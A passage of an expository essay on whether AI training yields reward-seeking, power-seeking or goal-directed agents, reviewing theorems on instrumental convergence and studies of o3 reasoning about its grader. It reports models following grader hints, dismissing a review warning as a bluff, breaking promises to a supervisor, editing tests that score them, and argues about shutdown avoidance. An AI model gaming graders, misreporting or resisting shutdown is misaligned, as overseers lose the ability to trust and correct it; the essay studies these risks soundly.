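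One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, agents that seek red objects score as well as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without making people care mainly about it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection *must* produce reward optimisers, but it leaves open which of the equally successful motives training will produce.

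### The case for reward-seeking

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted online, describes a dispute in which the writer Gwern told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some systems use a model to predict how much reward each plan would bring and choose the plan with the most, so reward plays a part in their decisions. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods without such a model, including REINFORCE.

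Language models raise a different problem for Turner's argument because, before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including the idea that AI systems seek reward. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner said in the essay that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a true reward optimiser.

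The range of tasks may matter as well. Recognising rubbish helps with one task, whereas working out what satisfies the grader (whatever scores the model's work) helps with nearly all of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore expect more reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. They use the same fact as Turner for the opposite purpose, since if a model that aims to please the grader scores as well as one that aims to do what its developers intended, training does not favour the first but cannot remove it either. When the grader makes mistakes, the model that follows the grader scores higher.

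### What models write about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They used an automated monitor to search the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thinking about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

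Metagaming became more common as training went on. On tests of alignment, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. The model wasn't just writing more, because metagaming also rose on a test where the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. Safety training then had very different effects on different tests:

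| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software task that cannot be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Incentive to answer questions badly | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misbehaviour on the log test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model began to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

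A model can also think about a grader without wanting its approval. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct test. The instructions ask o3 for one kind of number, odd or even, but a hint in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards the other kind. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. Sometimes it did so even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, after deciding that the warning was a bluff. But a model may suspect that somebody planted such a hint as a test, so its answer could reflect a guess about what the tester wants.

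### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, avoided this problem by keeping the hint out of the prompt. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their styles:

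gap = (how often the model uses style f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (how often it uses f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents have to describe styles on which the grader and users disagree, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a style might infer that users like it too.

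To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gap nearly always pointed to the party the model was trained to please, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same training run, using 36 copies of each. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other side was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the gap changed much less.

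Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
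|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. After learning that the grader rewards honesty, the model kept its promise nine times out of ten. In doing so it gave up a task that its developers wanted done, which comes close to Turner's test for a reward optimiser. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which could explain part of the drop in broken promises.

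The results are good evidence that this training run made o3's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They don't show whether o3 satisfies the VNM axioms. An agent that values only the grader's approval would break its promise in the first condition and keep it in the second, with the same utility function in both. An agent that values only honesty would keep its promise in both conditions, and either agent could satisfy every axiom. To detect a violation, the researchers would have to offer the model several gambles over the same outcomes, as Allais did with people.

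Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader. Both had learned to edit the tests that scored their work. On one point of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for Redwood's version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

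The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to released models. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, during training, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

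None of these experiments establishes why a model follows its grader. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may want to protect some other goal from being trained away. In the comments on the toy environment, one reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't take the reward so openly, because that would reveal its misalignment. The post's reply was that nothing in o3's training until then had penalized looking misaligned. The two motives would lead to different behavior if the model believed that no grader could affect it any longer. A model that valued only approval would then have nothing to pursue, while one that had been protecting another goal could start to act on it.

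## Whether most utility functions favour gaining resources

Drexler's three agents satisfy the axioms without doing anything alarming. One reply is that such agents are untypical, and that an agent maximising a randomly drawn utility function would probably try to stay in operation and gain resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. He also listed keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology as things that serve many goals.

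A small example shows why the reply is plausible and what it depends on. An agent chooses "go" or "stop", then moves left or right. If it went, moving left leads to outcome A and moving right leads to B. If it stopped, it gets C whichever way it moves. Suppose we draw the utilities of A, B and C independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, so going is best two times in three.

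But the agent might also care about what it does along the way. Then there are four possible outcomes: go-left, go-right, stop-left and stop-right. If we draw a utility for each of these, going is best only half the time. The agent has the same options as before, and we have changed only what counts as an outcome.

The difference grows with the number of moves. If nine left-or-right moves follow the first choice, going leads to 2⁹ = 512 end states, while stopping still leads to one. If utilities are assigned to end states, going is then best 512 times in 513. If they are assigned to action sequences, it is still best only half the time.

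The result also depends on how we draw the utilities. The table compares the uniform draw with one that sets each outcome's utility to 1 (good) or 0 (bad) by a separate coin toss.

| Utilities belong to | Draw | Go better | Stop better | Tied | Constant function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three end states | Uniform | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Four action sequences | Uniform | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three end states | Coin toss | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
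| Four action sequences | Coin toss | 3/16 | 3/16 | 5/8 | 1/8 |

The claim that almost no utility function is constant holds only for some ways of drawing the functions. Under the uniform draw, Drexler's indifferent agent has probability zero, because utilities drawn independently from a continuous range almost never match. Under the coin toss, a quarter of the utility functions on end states are constant. A draw that favoured functions with short descriptions would also give the constant function a positive probability, since few functions are easier to describe.

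### What Turner and colleagues proved

The best-known theorems on this subject are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The agent moves between finitely many states and gets a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy maximises total reward, with each reward discounted by a fixed factor γ per step of delay. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its reward function, which a trained system need not do.

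They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

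In the example, going leads to more power than stopping. An agent that stops stays in C forever, so its power is the average of one uniform draw, 1/2. An agent that goes can settle in either A or B, so its power is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3.

Turner and colleagues define "most" in a way that doesn't need the uniform draw. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative.

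Suppose that only the end states matter, and their rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these to A, B and C, and four of them make going best. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, there are three ways, of which one favours going and two produce a tie. A constant reward function has only one version, which produces a tie. The claim still holds in that case, because it requires only that at least as many versions favour going as favour not going, and both counts are zero.

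The proof swaps the rewards of A and C. If C is strictly the best in one version, the swap produces a version in which A is strictly the best. No two versions become the same after the swap, so at least as many versions favour going as favour stopping. Versions in which B is strictly the best add to the number that favour going.

This argument works for any starting function, but it counts every version equally. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. For instance, if simple functions are more likely and the swap turns a simple function into a complicated one, the two should not count equally.

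The agent must also be patient. If γ is 0, it considers only the reward in the next state, so it compares C with the junction that leads to A and B. Because the rewards are drawn independently, each of these two states is equally likely to have the higher reward.

### Shutdown, idleness and resources

Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited time, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than a given resting state, provided that there are others. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In their example, the video game Pac-Man with its usual rules but an arbitrary score, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. If there were 1,000 resting states with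 independent random rewards, being shut down would be best one time in 1,000.

The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to idle for ever in a given corner of a room, but it may still idle somewhere else. If the agent can stay in any state it reaches, it can do no better in the long run than go to the state it most prefers and stay there. An agent can therefore be "power-seeking" in this sense and still do nothing after its first few moves.

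The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal, though. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only one time in three. The same figures arise if a northern road leads to three towns and an eastern road leads to two of them slightly sooner. Going north keeps more options open, but it is a detour unless the traveller likes the third town best.

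All these results are about options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Money and energy usually give an agent more options, but getting them takes time and may close off other options, so the conjecture needs a separate argument.

Real agents are rarely optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that they are. They found that a decision process tends to seek power if it is "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing a setting, such as its goal, redirects its choices. Suppose an agent picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. In the example, it goes with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65. A rock is not retargetable, since no setting would make it move. The result therefore does not apply to the simplest null agents and cannot be used to estimate how common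 they are.

### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. Gallow draws each possible world's utility independently from a distribution symmetric around its mean, and the mean is the same for every world. If the agent makes a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, it is then equally likely to prefer either act, even if one brings it more resources.

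With three or more acts, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, because a gamble's expected utility is an average of several utilities and so is less often extreme. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others are coin tosses, each between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. If we draw the five utilities uniformly from 0 to 1, the certain act is best about 38% of the time and each coin toss about 31%.

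Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires leaves two possible futures, and changing them leaves one. If the value of each future is drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three, just as going was. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation does not depend on such a requirement, because it only needs the agent to compare its futures by its present desires.

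The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, but these need not be safe. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most nine rounds, there are ten plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If the agent is equally likely to choose each plan, it has a nine-in-ten chance of playing at least once.

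The example shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. But it works only because the safe option leaves the agent with no further choices, whereas in ordinary life staying alive usually leaves an agent with more. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. Without one, nobody can say how often the bias would favour survival.

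Gallow also thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to what an agent will pursue. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to spend his life pursuing it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Suppose seizing a factory would raise an agent's chance of success from 40% to 60%, while renting one would raise it to 70%. Seizing the factory promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but a rational agent would rent.

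### Thorstad on counting permutations

An agent may want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of catastrophe need to show that agents would want that much power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A defender can answer that these values belong in his utility function, and that few randomly drawn functions would include them. That is true, but the prediction then depends on whether an AI's values resemble a random draw.

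Thorstad presses this point with a problem he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in each of which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the original example, if stopping let the agent choose among ten versions of C, each with its own random utility, going would be best only two times in twelve.

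A defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but designers could then easily make them harmless. More plausibly, an agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. The number of states would then be a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number. The defender can still say that the world outside offers more important differences than Dreamland does. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what agents value, and the theorem was supposed to hold without any such claim.

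Thorstad also doubts that permuting an agent's values shows how the agent could easily have turned out. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. But his chance of avoiding a life of crime was not one in four, because his upbringing and ability to learn made some assignments far more likely than others.

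This is the best objection to treating "most" as a probability. It is a weaker reason for confidence about AI, because it shows only that the process that forms an agent's values matters. Thorstad thinks that modern systems learn enough about morality to avoid the worst errors. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is decent evidence that a model can identify what is wrong, but weaker evidence of what it would do.

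### Tarsney's defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general version of the claim, for any agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about. He considers every probability distribution over utility functions that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of functions and gives constant functions a probability of zero. He adds the last condition because an agent with a constant utility function has, in effect, no goals. That condition is reasonable for studying agents with goals, but it excludes Drexler's indifferent agent by assumption, so the result doesn't show that such agents are rare.

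Suppose there are three prizes. In a weak position, the agent can give any prize a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any prize an 80% chance, leaving 10% for each of the others. The agent can achieve any odds in the strong position that it could in the weak one, and can shift them further in any direction. Tarsney proves that in such cases every agent with a non-constant utility function strictly prefers the strong position.

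The agent will also take risks to reach the strong position. If it values one prize at 1 and the others at 0, its expected utility is 0.8 in the strong position and 0.5 in the weak one, so it would accept up to a 37.5% chance of ending with nothing. If it valued two prizes at 1, the figures would be 0.9 and 0.75, and it would accept a risk of up to about 17%.

The theorem says little about positions with different strengths. Suppose that the agent must choose between these two:

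| Position | Expected utility if two prizes are good | Expected utility if one prize is good |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one prize; the others get 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 |
| Give one prize 3/5; the others get 1/5 each | 4/5 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to remove its worst prize, while one that is hard to please prefers to raise the chance of its best. If we draw the three utilities from a uniform distribution, the position that lets the agent remove a prize is better two-thirds of the time. But other distributions that treat all the prizes alike can make either position almost certain to be better. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

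He thinks survival usually counts as a gain in power, because a living agent could do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. This holds only if we ignore the difference between being dead and being alive but idle. If the agent cares about that difference, the set of lotteries available to it while alive no longer includes the one it would get by dying.

Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents have preferences about their own actions. He suggests that, for all we know, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so a tendency towards power might remain. In the go-or-stop example, the tendency remains but weakens as utility depends more on the actions and less on the end state. The chance that going is best falls from two thirds towards a half.

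The defence is strongest where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive unless it already expected something very good or would lose a lot by trying to get it. If future AI systems face many rivals of similar strength, Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less. He also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. For example, if several friends would each accept whatever pizza anyone suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

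### Random goals and chosen goals

None of these theorems describes how an AI system gets its goals. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random.

For an earlier theorem about resources, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) modelled a universe of separate regions and an agent that adds up the utility of each. If the agent would lose at most 5 units of utility by stripping a region of its resources, and would gain 8 by using them elsewhere, leaving that region alone is not optimal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. The agent would then move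 resources into that region from regions it values less. Whether the theorem predicts that the agent will strip the region where people live or add to it therefore depends on the weights.

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible end states, one of which is shutdown. If its utilities are random, there is a 99.9% chance that it prefers some other state to shutdown. Now suppose that builders manage to make 95% of such systems rank shutdown highest whenever they are asked to shut down, and that the rest have random utilities. About 5% of the systems would then resist. We can use the theorem to predict how the failures will behave, but the overall risk depends almost entirely on how many there are. A rate of 5% would still be alarming for a very capable system.

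The failures are also unlikely to be random. A builder who makes a mistake usually gets a goal close to the intended one, and the difference can be harmless or serious. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but hardly dangerous. The agent whose goal was exactly 32 paperclips was also close to what its builder intended, but it was more dangerous.

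## Training and selection as the missing premise

The VNM axioms, like the theorems about random utility functions, do not explain where an AI system's goals come from. Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that nobody meant the axioms to explain this on their own.

Shah argued in his 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, that we can't infer that a system has goals merely from its intelligence. In a review of the post, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed, but doubted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings Shah was answering, had made that inference. On her reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that already has goals and concludes that it must maximise expected utility. Coherence arguments would then identify the right mathematics for such agents, but would not imply that anyone will build one.

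Kosoy expects goal-directed AI for practical reasons. She thinks people will need powerful systems to protect them from dangerous ones, and that this protection will require long-term planning in the physical world. Shah answered that a system can plan without seeking resources, as Google Maps does when it plans routes. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a map somebody gave it, whereas a system that builds its own model of the world will learn that resources are useful. But a planner could learn this without seeking resources. It could report that a bigger budget would help and leave the decision to its user. Kosoy argues more convincingly that a user who carries out a plan she can't understand is effectively an extension of the planner, so it hardly matters which of them acts.

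Shah later argued that the axioms contribute little to the case for danger, using the example of a world without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything. In that world, independence and continuity constrain almost nothing, and the axioms mainly require the system to rank outcomes without cycles. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous should think it dangerous there too, but it would be strange to derive the danger from transitivity, because the danger depends on which outcomes the system ranks highest.

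### A push towards coherence

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives the axioms a larger role in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, and lists Drexler's paragraph as a related argument. But she points out that a consideration can change what we should expect without ruling anything out. For example, if it is January in London, a warm day is much less likely but still possible.

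Her other point is that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's choice. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

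Grace applies this to an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits her to evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than she had for $5. Some utility function fits these purchases, perhaps one that assigns utility to accepting offers. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

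The pressure to change can come from the agent itself, from the people who build it, or from competitors that waste less. Grace expects the agent's new preferences to resemble its old ones. If a creature is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen, she thinks it is more likely to come to value the red ball at about twelve blue ones than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It would then waste fewer balls and so pursue them more effectively.

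The axioms also allow another repair. If the creature keeps its indifferences and applies transitivity, ten blue balls are as good as one red ball, which is as good as fifteen blue balls, so five extra blue balls are worth nothing to it. An agent that repaired all its preferences this way could end up like Drexler's indifferent agent. Settling on twelve seems more natural because the creature presumably prefers more balls to fewer, but the axioms don't require that preference.

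A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is odd but consistent, so it has no internal pressure to change. Grace notes that its owner may still want to change it. If the owner would pay at most $13 for a red ball and the creature buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have done badly. This extends the argument to more systems, but the pressure is towards what the owner wants rather than towards coherence. The owner would also correct a coherent machine that wanted the wrong things, and might tolerate an incoherent one whose mistakes did her no harm.

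Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature has a reason, by its own standards, to reform.

### Weak goals and strong goals

Shah replied that he had never meant to deny any of this. He thought the argument worked if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. He was objecting to people who assumed only that the agent was intelligent. It wasn't obvious to him that a superintelligent expert system would care about anything, or that the language model GPT-3 did.

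Grace then separated two senses of having goals. An agent *weakly* has goals if something draws it towards certain outcomes at least some of the time. It *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. With this distinction, the argument becomes:

1. People will build superintelligent machines.
2. These machines will weakly have goals.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser, and so to have them strongly.
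4. Superintelligent machines will therefore strongly have goals.

Shah agreed that this was roughly the structure, and that the second step was the one he questioned. He also accepted Grace's picture of a force that probably vanishes where an agent has no goals and whose strength elsewhere is unknown. This does not change Drexler's examples. A rock has no goals to strengthen, and an indifferent agent has no conflict to resolve. The force does act on the woman with circular preferences, because she wants things and keeps paying for swaps that leave her with what she had at the start.

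The word "imply" caused part of the trouble. Rob Bensinger pointed out that in ordinary speech it often means "make likely", while Shah meant it in the logical sense. Bensinger suggested "entail", which is now in the title of Shah's post. In a summary for AI Impacts that Shah approved, Grace also concluded that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that start with a minimal degree of it.

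Richard Ngo objected instead that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the number reaches zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor could not use those theorems to learn how a liver works. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would be a triumph if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use, but would still worry about anyone who designed an artificial liver to maximise its health points.

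The objection applies to Grace's argument because her argument relies on internal preferences, and she says in a footnote that she isn't sure what counts as one. She suggests that a preference tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. As Ngo says, this again defines preferences by behaviour. The definition has some content because it covers what the agent would do in other circumstances, but it assumes that we already know how to divide the world into outcomes. For example, the gym assistant looks wasteful only if we have already decided that money and access to the gym are what matter to it.

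### What the training grades

In a more recent comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that the post misses how the original argument works. His example was an agent that pays to trade apples, bananas and cherries in a circle. Although one can always say that the agent prefers histories with circular trades, almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will give low scores to circular trading and so remove that preference. He thinks evolution did the same to animals, which is why most of them behave from day to day as if they had ranked desires.

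The example of the woman who paid twopence to get her own apple back shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose a machine starts with her policy and two trainers grade its behavior. The first grades it on how much money it has left. The second gives it a point each day for copying a demonstrator who always swaps.

| Monday | Tuesday | Grade for money, in pence | Grade for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
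| Swap | Swap | −2 | 2 |
| Swap | Keep | −1 | 1 |
| Keep | Swap | −1 | 1 |
| Keep | Keep | 0 | 0 |

The first trainer removes the circular trades, as Yudkowsky says. The second reinforces them, and its grades for copying are the same utilities that Shah's construction assigned to her policy. So whether training removes odd preferences over histories depends on whether the trainer grades results or actions.

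Even the first trainer removes only the preferences that lower the machine's grade. If the machine would trade in circles on Sundays but is never trained on a Sunday, that habit may survive. Training on results also need not give the machine preferences about what happens after grading ends, because an agent whose utility depends only on the history up to that point can get full marks.

Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky by splitting his argument in two:

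- Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that remains to be filled in.
- If outcomes are what matters to it, a highly competent agent will show instrumental convergence, with frightening results.

On this view, Shah showed only that the argument needs the first part. An agent that wanted to avoid all planning and act at random would satisfy that desire perfectly without gaining any resources. The commenter accepts that training on outcomes can fill the gap, and strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and the commenter thinks the exception could matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe.

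The participants also disagreed about what to call the first part. One reader said that "coherence arguments" had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's, and that critics kept narrowing the term until it was easy to attack. The other side replied that Yudkowsky's comment combines a forecast that developers will keep training AI on long tasks with a claim about what effective agents are like, and that only the claim is a coherence argument. The narrower usage seems more helpful, because developers could make the forecast false by training their systems differently but can't change what follows from the axioms.

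Suppose the pupils in a classroom stock market don't care about their play money and just want share prices to show funny numbers. They will pass up easy profits, so their trading won't be coherent with respect to money. The reader who defended the wider usage answered that these pupils will soon run out of money, and that traders with consistent strategies will then set the prices. This answer is right about who ends up with influence, but it requires at least one trader who cares about money, and running out of money doesn't change what the other pupils want.

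Yudkowsky and his colleagues now state the premise openly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, lists goal-oriented behaviour as a separate claim, between the claims that AI will surpass humans and that it will pursue the wrong goals. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents. He became more inclined to expect this as deep reinforcement learning began to look like a more plausible route to general AI.

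In the same comment, Yudkowsky says that training on outcomes explains why AI carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, rather than forming arbitrary preferences too incoherent for hacking. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, reviews how people have used that attack and is much more sceptical, arguing that past definitions of instrumental convergence may be too unclear to have predicted anything. An attack that takes many steps is good evidence that a system can work persistently towards a result, but weaker evidence about what the system would want if nobody had given it a task.

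### Copying people and getting results

Language models have been trained in both ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text that somebody else wrote, which is close to being given points for copying. Later, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, builds much of *Foom & Doom 2* on this difference. He gives some admittedly invented figures for the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a hard theorem:

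| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After training on checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300. That is about 156 doublings from pretraining and 8 from the rest, so imitation accounts for around 95% of the doublings. Byrnes concludes that language models got their abilities mostly by imitating people, and that human-like habits came with them. He warns that this may stop being true if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning.

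However, the count of doublings can mislead. A model that succeeds 30% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and training grades the model's results during those last eight doublings. So a part of training that is small when measured in doublings could have a large effect on what the model aims for.

Byrnes is more worried about future systems that learn without copying anyone. He describes a learner with no social instincts that watches a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it wants some, but seeing him queue doesn't make it want to do the same. A system like this would get its desires from its reward function. Byrnes expects it to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit, unless somebody works out how to write a reward function that makes it care about them.

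He also thinks that training on results will make language models less trustworthy, because an agent that behaves well only until it can gain by behaving badly can score at least as high as one that always behaves well. How much less trustworthy it makes them is an open question. Some early training environments rewarded cheating because of bugs that developers can fix. The studies of o3 and its grader are consistent with the general concern, as they found that the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it predicted the grader would reward.

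### Selection without goals

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like a drive for resources in a system that has no representation of them. In the discussion of Shah's post, someone remarked that no chess program had ever shut down other programs to free up computing power, and a commenter described how one might. Suppose a program like AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, explores many lines early in a game and fills the computer's memory. The operating system then closes other programs to make room. With more memory, the chess program searches further and wins more often, so training reinforces the wasteful early search.

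The program never represents the other software, and every move it makes is a legal chess move. The scenario requires some bad luck, since a programmer could prevent it by setting a firm memory limit. But it shows that a system in Drexler's closed world can affect things outside that world through the machine it runs on, whether or not it has a utility function over them.

Competition might favour goals more directly. In a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, a post about whether all capable minds end up as VNM agents, a reader argued that agents caring only about the distant future will outcompete the rest. Other things being equal, an agent that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. The reader called the claim self-evident, because one can define "outcompete" as having more effect on the distant future.

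The argument depends mostly on that definition. In reply, another commenter suggested that an agent might get the best results by creating others that care about different things. For example, a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics may need help from neighbouring branches, and it might do better with assistants who love mathematics in general than with ones it has to supervise. That mind would then have shaped the future, but most of the minds in that future would not share its goal.

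The post suggests that VNM agents may be only one of several self-reinforcing patterns, and offers economies as a possible alternative. An economy can grow steadily more powerful while violating independence. Suppose Ann has £100 and Bob has £80, and whoever bids more for a field decides its use. If there is no chance of a storm, Ann wins and makes it a park. If a storm is possible, she first spends £30 on protecting her house. She then has only £70, so if no storm comes, Bob outbids her and builds a car park. This violates independence because the chance of a storm changes what the economy does when no storm comes.

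Ann and Bob each acted sensibly, and they may share no standard by which the economy would do better if it kept to a single ranking. The example therefore challenges the expectation that selection for power will produce VNM preferences at every level. The post's author admits to having no theory of how an economy protects itself from thieves and armies, and also has no theory of how a VNM agent would stay intact.

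### Starting from competence

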